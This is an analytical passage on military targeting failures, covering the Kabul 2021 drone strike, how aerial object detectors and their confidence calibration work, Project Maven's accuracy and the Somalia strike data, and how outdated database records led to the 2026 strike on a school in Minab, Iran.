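McKenzie took the rockets as evidence that the compound had been an ISIS-K site, but the Times found that it was the home of Ahmadi's boss, whose family said they had lived there for 40 years. If plots are the size assumed for al-Mansur, a circle with a radius of 200 metres contains about 310 houses. A report can therefore identify the right neighbourhood but give almost no information about a particular house. General Said similarly thought that the intelligence itself had probably been sound, and that the failure was in connecting it to "that house and that car".

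After making the connection, the military put most of its effort into the car. McKenzie said that his forces had followed many other people that day, but none as closely, because they lacked the resources. Said told reporters that the military never tracked the Corolla it should have been looking for. Watching Ahmadi for eight hours therefore also occupied drones that might have found the real threat.

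### An honest mistake or a faulty method

Said interviewed 29 people, 22 of whom had been directly involved in the strike. His report is classified, but a one-page summary, the Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), attributes the deaths to execution errors, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. ("CIVCAS" means civilian casualties.) Said found no violation of the law of war. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the August 29, 2021, Strike in Kabul, Afghanistan* (2022) lists the office's own evaluation, which also contains classified information and is not public.

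The communication problems were partly technical, because staff supporting the drones could add context for the strike team only through a secure chat system. A defence official said in the Associated Press' *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike* (2021) that better communication might have raised more doubts but might not have prevented the strike. This is plausible for the identification of Ahmadi, because sharing the same suspicious readings more widely would not have made them better evidence. It is less convincing for the children, since the CIA's analysts had seen what the strike team missed.

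Said called the strike "an honest mistake". He told Stars and Stripes that the team's conclusions were wrong but "not unreasonable" given the intelligence it had, though he accepted that this intelligence could also be read as benign. He had weeks to study the material, while the team had hours and was expecting another bombing. To counter confirmation bias, he mainly recommended having someone present whose job is to challenge the team's reading. TRT World's *'God will punish them'* reports that the Pentagon decided in December 2021 to discipline nobody.

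Commanders can also have good reason to act on less than certainty. The previous bombing had killed more than 180 people, and waiting for proof could have allowed another. That would justify telling the decision-maker that the threat was possible and that waiting would be dangerous, but the strike team instead concluded with "reasonable certainty" that the car was an imminent threat. The military had also already closed the airport gates to protect the people there, which weakens the case for acting without proof. The case is weaker still if the attack was no longer due that day.

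Critics mostly accept that the team was sincere. Hina Shamsi, a lawyer for the victims' relatives, said that the military "saw what they wanted to see". In the Just Security essay, the former official, who had watched many hours of drone footage, defends the crews' professionalism but argues that "honest mistake" is too narrow a verdict. A soldier at a checkpoint who fires at a speeding car decides in seconds, but a drone strike follows procedures that the military has developed over many years. Those procedures allowed the team to count a laptop bag and some water containers as confirmation, and to treat Naser as a fighter because he had met Ahmadi, whom they had already misidentified.

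Micah Zenko, a political scientist who studies American drone strikes, says in The Intercept's *No Accountability in Military Probe of Kabul Drone Strike* that everyone was primed to look for another car bomb after the airport bombing, and that the short deadline encouraged mental shortcuts. In his view, such disasters almost always come from the assessment of intelligence, which the military refuses to discuss, and earlier reviews had recommended much the same remedies.

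Said warned against drawing wider conclusions from the Kabul strike, which he considered unique because most strikes of this kind follow days of surveillance. McKenzie also said that there had been no time to develop a pattern of life, yet he insisted that eight hours of observation meant that the strike was "not a rushed strike". Both can be true, since eight hours is a long time to follow a car but not to find out who is driving it. Said thought the time was too short to reach sound conclusions, according to JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021).

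Watching Ahmadi for longer would probably have helped in Kabul, because his commute would have looked the same the next day. But longer surveillance is not enough if nobody learns who the person is. In Takhar, the military said it had tracked its target for nearly six months, yet the best public evidence suggests it killed someone else. In Uruzgan, the drone crew read prayer and the absence of visible weapons as signs of the Taliban, much as the Kabul team read careful loading as a sign of a bomb. Kabul is hard to treat as a freak event when similar mistakes were made more than a decade earlier, and these similarities favour the critics' view that the method itself is at fault.

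These three cases can't show how often the method fails, because all three are famous for having gone wrong. McKenzie contrasted the Kabul strike with a drone strike in Nangarhar province two days earlier, which he said had killed an important attack planner and disrupted ISIS-K's plans. If he was right, the Nangarhar strike counts in favour of the method. At the same briefing, a reporter asked whether the Pentagon would review that strike too, and the press secretary said no.

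## Software that recognises objects in aerial images

In Uruzgan and Kabul, people watched the drone video and decided what they were looking at. Since 2017, the US military has also had software for part of this work. Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that later produced Maven Smart System, began by training software to pick out people, vehicles and buildings in drone video. Such software, called a detector, can show an analyst where an object is and roughly what type it is.

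### From pixels to a box

A digital image is a grid of numbers that record the brightness or colour of each pixel. To build a detector, people draw boxes around the objects in thousands of images and label each box, for example as "truck". A neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers, then produces its own boxes and labels for the same images. Training gradually changes the network's numbers until its boxes and labels are close to the human ones.

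On a new image, a typical detector works in four steps:

1. The network picks up small patterns such as edges and corners, then combinations of them, such as a long rectangle with a shadow down one side.
2. At thousands of places in the image, it proposes a box and calculates a score from 0 to 1 for each label it has learned.
3. Where several boxes with the same label overlap heavily, the software keeps only the one with the highest score, so that one truck doesn't get five boxes.
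4. The software deletes every box that scores below a chosen threshold and draws the rest on the screen.

Engineers call the score the detector's confidence. It depends on how closely the pixels match patterns from the training images, and boxes scoring 0.9 will not necessarily be right nine times out of ten.

The threshold trades missed objects against false alarms. Suppose a set of images contains 100 missile launchers and many similar trucks. With invented but realistic numbers, the results might look like this:

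| Threshold | Launchers found | Launchers missed | False alarms | Boxes that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 60 | 5 | 89% |
| 0.5 | 75 | 25 | 75 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 95 | 5 | 855 | 10% |

The best threshold depends on which mistake is worse. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote the book *Project Maven*, says in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026) that military officials told her they would take more risk at sea, where a missed shot hits water, than in a city. A review of her book in Inside Story concludes that Maven's founders mainly wanted to prevent the deaths of soldiers and gave little attention to civilian casualties. People with that priority could reasonably choose a low threshold, since an undetected fighter may kill someone while a false alarm takes an analyst a few seconds to check. But a low threshold is safe for civilians only if the analyst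 examines each box.

Video makes both kinds of mistake more frequent. Manson told Hendrix that Maven's first detectors, which the team sent to Baledogle airfield in Somalia, checked each frame separately, so the boxes flickered. At 30 frames a second, a detector that finds a truck in 90 percent of frames misses it in three frames a second on average. One false box in every 1,000 frames adds up to 108 an hour. The analysts found the display distracting and soon stopped using it. A specialist later helped them adjust it, including whether it marked objects with an outline or a solid blob. A blob could cover anything on a person's shoulder, including a weapon.

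### Why "vehicle detected" does not identify the driver

The software labels an object "vehicle" when its pixels resemble the vehicles in the training images. Zemari Ahmadi's white Corolla and an ISIS-K bomber's white Corolla would get the same label and almost the same confidence score. Raising that score from 60 to 99 percent would make it more certain that the object was a car, but would not change the chance that the driver was hostile.

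Engineers could train a network on a label such as "hostile vehicle", but the people labelling the images would need to know who was in each vehicle. If they guessed from the video, the network would learn to reproduce their guesses.

An analyst learns much more from an object's type when only armies use such objects. A correct "tank" label is strong evidence of a military object, although the tank may be a wreck. Detectors should therefore be more useful against a conventional army than against insurgents who drive ordinary cars.

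### Measuring overconfidence

Engineers usually measure a detector's calibration with the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort its detections into bands by score, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and compare the average confidence in each band with the share of detections that were right. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of detections in each band:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

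Here *n<sub>b</sub>* is the number of detections in band *b*, and *N* is the total number of detections. Suppose one band has 600 detections with an average confidence of 90 percent, of which 80 percent are right, and another has 400 with an average confidence of 60 percent, of which 55 percent are right. The gaps are 10 and 5 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5, or 8 points.

The gap between confidence and accuracy was far larger in a US Air Force test that Major General Daniel Simpson described in 2021. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, engineers first gave an experimental program data from a sensor that viewed one surface-to-surface missile at an angle. They then used another sensor to look for several missiles from almost directly above. With the second sensor, the program was right about 25 percent of the time,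 but its confidence was about 90 percent. A commander who trusted those scores would expect about 10 errors in 100 detections, when there would be about 75.

Simpson blamed the training data and did not think the result was a reason to abandon such software. He gave round figures and did not say how many images the test used. The sensor and the number of missiles also changed, so the new angle may not explain the whole drop. The test is good evidence that a detector can be badly overconfident in unfamiliar conditions, but it can't show how often this happens.

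Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot, attributes such failures to training data with too many images from one viewpoint. A driverless-car company can send its cars out to film more streets, but an air force can't easily photograph Russian or Chinese missiles from every angle. Researchers therefore increasingly generate artificial images from the real ones they have.

Even a low expected calibration error (ECE) can be misleading, because it covers only the boxes that the detector drew. A missed truck has no confidence score, so a detector can miss most of the trucks and still be well calibrated. The average can also hide opposite errors. If a detector gives 80 percent confidence to each of 100 detections in the desert and 100 in snow, and 95 of the desert detections and 65 of the snow detections are right, the ECE is zero even though the detector is overconfident in snow.

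Calibration also depends on the base rate. Suppose detections with a confidence of 90 percent are right nine times out of ten on a missile base where half of the long, boxy vehicles are launchers. On a ring road where only one in 1,000 such vehicles is a launcher, detections with the same score would be right less than 1 percent of the time.

### Recent tests in changed conditions

Newer research still finds overconfidence on unfamiliar images. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) attributes it largely to fine visual detail, such as texture and sharp edges. Networks often use this detail as a shortcut, but it tends to change more than an object's overall shape when conditions change.

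Engineers usually correct a network's confidence with temperature scaling. They take a labelled sample of images and find one number by which to divide all the network's raw scores, so that its confidence matches its accuracy on that sample. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compares 16 networks on satellite-type images, including images with artificial cloud. At the third level of cloud, temperature scaling did not reduce the average calibration error. The error was higher for networks first trained on satellite images, where it went from 0.400 to 0.403, than for general-purpose networks, where it went from 0.241 to 0.251.

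A different final layer, based on a statistical method (a Gaussian process), gave the least overconfident results in changed conditions but was worse calibrated on clear images. The researchers tested networks that label whole images or areas rather than draw boxes around objects, and they trained only the last part of each network. Results could differ with real cloud or full training.

Research on driving offers more direct evidence about the boxes that detectors draw around objects. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews an experiment in which a detector was trained on one collection of street images and tested on another, where most of its errors were missed objects. In a separate experiment with artificial fog, recalibration improved the confidence scores, but the detector still placed its boxes less accurately. Missed objects are especially dangerous if staff use a detector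 to look for civilians, because a family that it misses produces no box or warning and the yard looks empty on the screen.

Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, likewise found that standard remedies fail to adapt when conditions change. They adjusted each detection's confidence according to how common similar objects were in the training data, which worked better in both familiar and changed conditions.

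Another approach is to check whether new aerial images differ from the training images. Almansour and Tonguz (2026) tested three open-source tools for this in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*. The tools differed in how well they detected changes and in speed, which matters on a drone with little computing power. A crew warned by such a tool could know to distrust the scores, but not which boxes were wrong.

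None of these experiments used a military detector, and armed forces may have more suitable training data. But the experiments show that the problem in the Air Force test still existed in 2026, and that armed forces can't solve it by adjusting the scores once before deployment.

### Maven's accuracy figures

*U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* summarises a 2024 Bloomberg report that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time in tests, against 84 percent for human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. The training data came disproportionately from deserts, and the software did worse elsewhere. Military Times, also citing Bloomberg, put Maven's accuracy below 30 percent in adverse conditions such as bad weather.

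Maven therefore made about two and a half times as many errors as the analysts, but these figures don't separate missed objects from false alarms. A detector that misses 40 of 100 tanks and one that mislabels 40 of 100 cars could both score 60 percent, but the second is much more dangerous to civilians.

Accuracy also varied greatly between places and over time. In a Middle East trial in December 2017, the share of correct identifications rose from about 60 to about 80 percent in just over a week, after several software updates. But according to figures from Manson's book, cited in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), the first models were less than 30 percent accurate in new terrain and at times less than 10 percent.

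In early 2022, the models were not ready for Ukraine's snow or for tanks. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson recounted that American staff gathered more satellite images and had companies retrain the models overnight, after which the models began finding Russian vehicles. The 2024 figures therefore describe older models and are a poor guide to current ones. But camouflage is still a problem. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times in 2026 that automatic targeting captured less than half of the targets because they were camouflaged.

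### Barisha, 2019: a correct detection before a disputed attack

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha, a village in north-western Syria. Most American surveillance was aimed at the compound. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, combines two accounts of what happened about 300 metres away.

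One account comes from Manson's book, which revealed that Maven had flagged a vehicle that the people watching had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack. The other comes from Barakat, a 35-year-old farm labourer, who told NPR that helicopters fired on him and two friends on their way home from an olive press. His friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, died. Barakat lost his right arm and part of the use of his left hand. The US military rejected his claim that it had harmed civilians.

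An accuracy test would count this detection as a success, because the software found a real vehicle that people had not found. If Barakat's account is right, the error was treating the people in the vehicle as a threat. The commander had some reason for concern, since a vehicle close to a raid may be carrying reinforcements, and an early warning about armed men could have saved American lives. The published accounts don't establish what else the commander knew or whether anyone tried to find out who was inside.

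Without Maven, the vehicle might have passed unnoticed. Once the software had flagged it, someone had to decide quickly whether the people inside were hostile, and the detection did not help them decide. A detector that finds more vehicles will create more such decisions, so a force that improves its detection also needs more capacity to identify people.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi also examined whether strikes in Somalia became more or less harmful after Maven arrived there in December 2017. The analysis, published with The Intercept as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, compares Airwars' records for the two years before and after that date. Airwars compiles local reports of strikes and civilian harm. The figures here are its minimum counts, as given in Bot Mutiny, and the deaths per strike are calculated from these counts.

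| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the larger number of strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The rise in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

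The increase in the share of strikes that harmed civilians, from about 9 of 64 (1 in 7) to about 31 of 153 (1 in 5), could be partly due to chance. If the underlying risk had not changed, a gap at least this large would appear more than a quarter of the time.

It is also not entirely clear which deaths the analysis includes. Its two periods add up to at least 104 deaths, but Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives a minimum of 91 for the whole campaign since 2007, counting only deaths that the US confirmed or for which Airwars judged the reporting fair. Unless Airwars has since revised its records, the analysis presumably includes some less well-supported reports.

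Even if the counts are right, American policy changed at about the same time. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". According to The Intercept (2020), this removed the requirement for near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill civilians. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. All of these changes could increase both the number of strikes and the harm from each.

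The looser rules took effect about nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period includes strikes under both sets of rules. A better comparison would treat those nine months separately. If harm had already risen by December 2017, Maven could not have caused that part of the increase.

The arrival date is also a poor guide to when Maven could have affected strikes. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, recounts that special operations troops in Somalia found the software useless, disconnected it, and used it again only after a Maven contractor came to help. Some strikes in the "after" period therefore probably took place while the software was disconnected.

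Later strike numbers fit the policy explanation better. Common Dreams cites a count of 63 American strikes in Somalia in 2019, 51 during President Biden's four-year term, and 96 in 2025 before the year ended. Maven spread through the US military under Biden, yet strikes in Somalia fell during his term and rose sharply after Trump returned.

Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The data support this conclusion, which counts against confident claims that the software protects civilians. But they don't show that Maven increased harm either, despite what the headline may suggest. Looser rules could have hidden a small benefit from the software, or caused an increase in harm that seems to come from the software. Shabibi acknowledges that AI's role is nearly impossible to establish because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes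 used it.

In a rare disclosure in February 2024, CENTCOM's chief technology officer said that Maven had helped to identify the targets of recent strikes in Iraq. Airwars reports that the Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty from the strikes, whom the group identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. It is unclear whether a mistaken detection contributed to his death. To measure Maven's effect, researchers would need to know for every strike whether the software had flagged the target and what human analysts had concluded without it.

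### The case for using detectors

The best argument for detectors is that there are far more images than people can examine. CSIS reports that drones in Iraq and Afghanistan sometimes filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage. In 2022, an executive at the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. At that rate, keeping up with Maxar would take about 31,000 analysts.

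This weakens the comparison between 60 and 84 percent, which assumes that people look at every image. If analysts can watch only 5 percent of the footage and find 84 percent of the objects in it, they will find about 4 percent of all the objects. A detector that finds 60 percent of the objects in all the footage will find about fourteen times as many. It will also produce false alarms throughout, so it is most useful for choosing what people should examine.

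People also miss things in the footage they do watch. During a live American raid, a Maven detector found someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had noticed. Manson told Hendrix that this helped persuade even sceptics on the Maven team.

Some defenders make much stronger claims. Kraus quotes a Maven team member who witnessed American forces attack their own side in 2011 and told Manson, "The machine can't be worse than a human." Human analysts did better than Maven in tests, which contradicts this as a general claim. Another team member argued that the ten civilians killed in Kabul in 2021 would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the use of Maven on drone video. A detector would have labelled Ahmadi's Corolla a car and the men around it people, which the strike team already knew. It might also have drawn boxes around the children in the courtyard, and someone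 might then have stopped the strike, but the CIA's analysts did see children and their warning arrived too late.

Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) make a more specific proposal in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, a report for the research organisation CNA. They reviewed thousands of incidents to find causes of civilian harm that AI might help address. In one, a pilot wrongly connected information about a threat with a place where there were civilians and friendly troops, and attacked it. Software that compared the threat's reported position with the pilot's aim point could catch some mistakes like this, and engineers could test it on past incidents before anyone relied on it.

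Defenders also argue that faster analysis leaves more time for judgement. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* presents AI as a way to make target vetting quicker and more accurate. This would reduce harm if staff used the saved time to check each target more carefully, but they can also use it to process more targets. According to GZERO Media (2026), Manson reports that Maven Smart System's capacity rose from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 after the military added large language models, while the ability to cross-check targets declined. If one target in ten were wrong both before and after the change, the number of wrong targets would rise from 100 a day to 500.

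## Combined displays and outdated target records

Maven Smart System shows commanders a detector's boxes on a map together with radar signals, intercepted communications, drone video and the military's own target records. Combining several sensors and databases into one picture is usually called data fusion.

Maven draws on more than 150 data inputs, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times in September 2026. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said commanders used to consult "eight or nine systems" and now have "a single visualization tool" (quoted in Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*).

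Typical fusion software works in four steps:

1. It converts each input to a common format, with a position, a time and a type of object.
2. It works out which inputs concern the same thing, usually because their positions and times are close together.
3. It merges the matching inputs into one entry, for example by keeping the most precise position and the most specific label.
4. It draws the entry on the map as a symbol that the user can click.

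Fusion is useful because different sensors have different gaps. A listening station may identify a type of radar from its signal but locate it only to within a few kilometres. A satellite image gives a vehicle's exact position but may not show clearly what type it is. Together they can both identify and locate a missile launcher. A shared screen can also reveal a conflict between two sources that were previously held in separate systems, if both are connected to it.

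Matching can also wrongly combine information about different things. In Kabul, people made this mistake without software when they applied intelligence about an ISIS-K Corolla to Zemari Ahmadi's car.

### How an old record comes to look new

A fused entry can have four different dates: when a sensor last observed the object, when an analyst last judged what it was, when someone last edited the record, and when the software last copied it to the map. Suppose an analyst identified a barracks in 2012, a colleague corrected the spelling of its name in 2021, and the software copied the record to the map this morning. If the display shows only the latest date, the 2012 identification will look a few hours old.

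Even records of buildings go out of date, because a building's use can change. Suppose analysts are 98 percent sure that a building is military when they record it, and that 2 percent of such buildings pass to civilian use each year. After ten years without a check, the record would have about an 80 percent chance of being right, so about 200 of 1,000 such records would be wrong. Unless designers had made the symbols change with age, each building's symbol would look the same as on the first day.

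Copying also creates duplicate records. An analyst copies a database entry into a target folder, a planner copies the folder into a list, and another agency imports the list into its own database. Fusion software that reads both databases will find two entries that agree on the position and the label. The entries may have different dates and come from different agencies, so they look like two sources.

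### When the second source is a copy of the first

Suppose a building has a 1 percent chance of being a military target, which is odds of 1 to 99. Two sources then report that it is one, and each such report is ten times as likely if the building really is a target. If the sources are independent, an analyst can multiply the odds by both ratios:

$$\frac{1}{99} \times 10 \times 10 = \frac{100}{99}$$

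Treating the two sources as independent gives a probability of about 50 percent. But if the second source copied the first, it adds no evidence, and the odds are only 10 to 99, a probability of about 9 percent. Counting further copies as independent makes the error much larger.

| Reports on the screen | Probability if all are independent | Probability if all copy one report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
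| 2 | 50% | 9% |
| 3 | 91% | 9% |
| 4 | 99% | 9% |

Even a small chance that the second report copies the first makes their agreement weaker evidence. Suppose an independent second source would report "target" for 80 percent of real targets and 8 percent of other buildings, and there is a 1 in 10 chance that the second report is a copy. A copy agrees with the first report whatever the building is. The second report would therefore agree for 82 percent of real targets (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8) and about 17 percent of other buildings (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.08). The ratio of these two rates drops from 10 to about 4.8, and the final probability that the building is a target falls from 50 percent to about 33 percent. If the chance of copying is one half, the probability is about 14 percent.

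People can repeat an earlier judgement without knowing it. An analyst who opens a new satellite image already labelled "naval facility" may look for signs of a naval facility and find some. If the analyst then marks the site as reviewed, the next person will see a recent confirmation in the record, even though it partly repeats the old judgement.

### An ageing database

The US military keeps basic facts about foreign installations in MIDB, a database that dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual updates. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) is responsible for it. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, described MIDB as "unable to meet current needs", according to *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, a June 2026 Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times.

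A replacement for MIDB, called MARS, automates more of the work but is years behind schedule. Both systems are in use, but MIDB is still the authoritative source under non-public targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. In the doctrine, the Pentagon also acknowledges that the military has no single system that all its targeting staff can use to share data.

Records tend to be oldest for places that the military did not expect to attack. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that some targeting data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old in the mid-2010s, and that staff worked double shifts and weekends to update it by hand. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, the agencies began to update several thousand outdated targets there, and updating the most important ones took more than a year. The New York Times (2026) reported that Iran's navy had been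 a low priority for the DIA, which concentrated on Iranian missiles, China and North Korea.

MIDB is also the national database for no-strike lists, so checking those lists is a weak safeguard against errors in MIDB. If an old entry labels a school as a barracks, and nobody has entered the school separately, a search of the no-strike list will find nothing. Staff could take that as a second confirmation that the building is a barracks, although both results come from the same gap in the database.

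Wes Bryant, who worked on civilian harm at the Pentagon from 2024, told the Associated Press that people there knew the no-strike list was out of date. Bryant's office stopped working on updates to the list after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*.

### From naval base to primary school

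The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school stood in Minab, a city in southern Iran about 26 kilometres from the Strait of Hormuz. Its two-storey building had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

Satellite images that The New York Times examined show that a fence went up between the building and the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers near the building disappeared, and three public entrances opened. A sports field appeared on the asphalt, and the walls turned blue and pink. The new walls and entrances seem to have been complete by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows play markings on the ground.

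The school also had an online presence for years. Reuters found it in a scan of Iranian business listings, as Albergotti (2026) recounts in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. It is unclear exactly when the school opened. The school, some of whose pupils were children of Guard officers, remained inside the outer wall of the Guard's compound, so someone glancing at a map could still have mistaken it for part of the base.

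In 2019, a US intelligence analyst reviewing possible targets in Iran noticed the changes and made a note of them. The analyst used a digital tool not connected to the official target database, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg, and commanders never received the information. The New York Times reported that the analyst also told one other person.

Fusion software should expose this kind of conflict, but it cannot compare a record with a note it does not receive. Nobody corrected the entry, although the building came up for review several more times in later years.

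According to The New York Times, targeting staff in 2026 were using images that nobody had updated for seven years. The images' age is only part of the explanation, because images from about 2019 should already have shown the coloured walls and play markings visible in the 2018 commercial image. Unless the military's images were much worse than the commercial one, the staff lacked a reason to look at them and reconsider what the building was.

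### The days before the strike

In late February 2026, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air attack on Iran, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The following account of the preparations comes mostly from unnamed officials, including some who took part in the Pentagon's investigation and spoke to Bloomberg.

The Guard's navy was a high priority for CENTCOM, which was planning the attack. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven under its old classification, along with many other potential targets. The site was then included in the recommended targets for the first day. People briefed on the early findings told The New York Times that the DIA's coding labelled the school building itself as military, and that CENTCOM officers created the coordinates from that data.

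Staff used to spend hours preparing a list of proposed targets, which includes assessing how each serves the aims of the operation. With Maven, much of this work took several minutes. The officials said that the demand for speed and gaps in the information about the site had together created the conditions for the mistake.

Several kinds of review could still have caught the error. Vetting by the intelligence agencies was still optional. One former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg it would be "unthinkable" to skip vetting for the opening day of a war, and CENTCOM did vet targets beforehand. Either the Minab site was not vetted, or nobody noticed the school during vetting. Albergotti's sources said human reviewers would also normally have looked over the targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they saw an anomaly, they could ask for software to compare older and newer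 images pixel by pixel, but it is unclear whether anyone asked.

Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* points out that a legal review based on the DIA's classification would not have revealed that the classification was wrong. No one from a civilian harm mitigation team looked at the site, partly because few such staff remained.

Vetting, legal review and a commander's approval can look like three confirmations of a target even when all three rely on the same database entry about what the building is. Each reviewer may also feel safer knowing that the others have looked. The published accounts don't show that a duplicate record misled anyone at Minab, but repeated approvals based on a single record can create the same false confidence as duplicate records can.

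*US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a July 2026 CNN article by Cohen, cites three sources who said that senior commanders had bypassed warnings in important databases that intelligence on potential Iranian targets was badly out of date. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency". The sources also said that the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school.

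How damning this is depends partly on how many targets carried such a warning. If most Iranian entries were years old, most would have carried one, and the school's entry would not have stood out. Commanders could still have postponed strikes on the oldest entries or had someone compare them with current images, since a fixed naval base would probably still be there a few days later. They may have feared that waiting would give Iran time to move ships or fire first, but that is a much stronger reason to hit launchers and vessels quickly than to hit an old building nobody had recently checked.

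### The morning of 28 February

It was a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. News reached the school that bombs had begun falling on Tehran at about 9.40 a.m., and staff phoned parents and asked them to collect their children. At 10.15, state media announced that schools across the country were closing. One father collected his ten-year-old son and offered two young relatives a lift, but they said their father was on his way. About ten minutes later, he heard the explosions.

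A UN fact-finding mission later placed the attack between 10.30 and 11.30 and counted seven detonation points across the school and the base. According to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026), the mission found that the first missile to hit the school struck the lower floor. Children moved upstairs, and a second missile struck the upper floor.

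Bloomberg also reported two missiles, both Tomahawks, which are long-range cruise missiles. Just Security describes three impacts, and the Associated Press could not verify the number. The number doesn't affect the main point about targeting, which is that the weapons appear to have accurately hit coordinates for the wrong building. The mission concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact", rather than hit by a stray missile aimed at the base. The bombs in Takhar similarly hit the phone they were aimed at, but the best evidence indicates that they hit the wrong man.

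### The number of dead

Airwars spent months matching public information to individual victims, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Airwars has named 157 dead, including 123 children, none older than 13. It estimates that 157 to 168 people were killed and 95 to 111 injured.

The public prosecutor in Minab gave a final toll of 156: 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 teachers, one teacher's unborn child, seven parents, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*).

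| Source of the figure | People killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Minab prosecutor, in DeCamp | 156, including an unborn child | 120 pupils |
| Airwars, in The Philadelphia Inquirer | 157 to 168 | 123 named |
| Iranian state media, in The Philadelphia Inquirer | 168 | Most |
| Iranian officials, in The New York Times | At least 175 | Most |
| Iranian state media, in Cohen | 182 | 168 |

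Bloomberg reported a still higher figure of nearly 200 dead in June, but its September investigation put the toll at more than 150. Airwars' count is the most reliable because it is based on names. The figure of 182 may come from a misunderstanding, since one account of what state media reported gives 168 as the total number of dead and another gives it as the number of children killed. The UN mission's figure of more than 150 dead is not conclusive, because it relies at least partly on Iranian officials.

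### People, software and reliance on software

In March 2026, sources in two news reports mostly blamed people rather than AI. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, and that it was probably a common human error in wartime. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officers, blamed the people who compile target lists for missing the changes in the satellite images.

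Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more information than human staff. An internet search or a comparison of old and new images might well have revealed the school. This is a good argument for building such a check, but it doesn't show that the software CENTCOM was using in February ran one.

The Pentagon's investigators found that some CENTCOM personnel had relied too much on the AI in Maven, according to officials who described the investigators' work to Bloomberg six months later. Some staff expected Maven to flag outdated information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. The officials could not explain where this expectation came from.

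Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. They added that users of tools like Maven often come to understand them differently from what the contract provides.

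If both accounts are right, each side thought checking the age of the data was someone else's job. The military gave Maven old records, and some of its users thought it would have warned them if the records were old, so they could take the absence of a warning as evidence that the target was sound. But if the software never checks for a problem, the absence of a warning is equally likely whether or not there is one. Its likelihood ratio is 1, so it isn't evidence either way.

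CNN's account of bypassed warnings seems to conflict with this, since staff who saw warnings would not have needed to assume that the software would provide them. But the two reports may concern different people and different screens. A commander could have known that the databases contained old intelligence while a planner further down the process saw only Maven's map. Alternatively, one set of sources may be mistaken or protecting colleagues.

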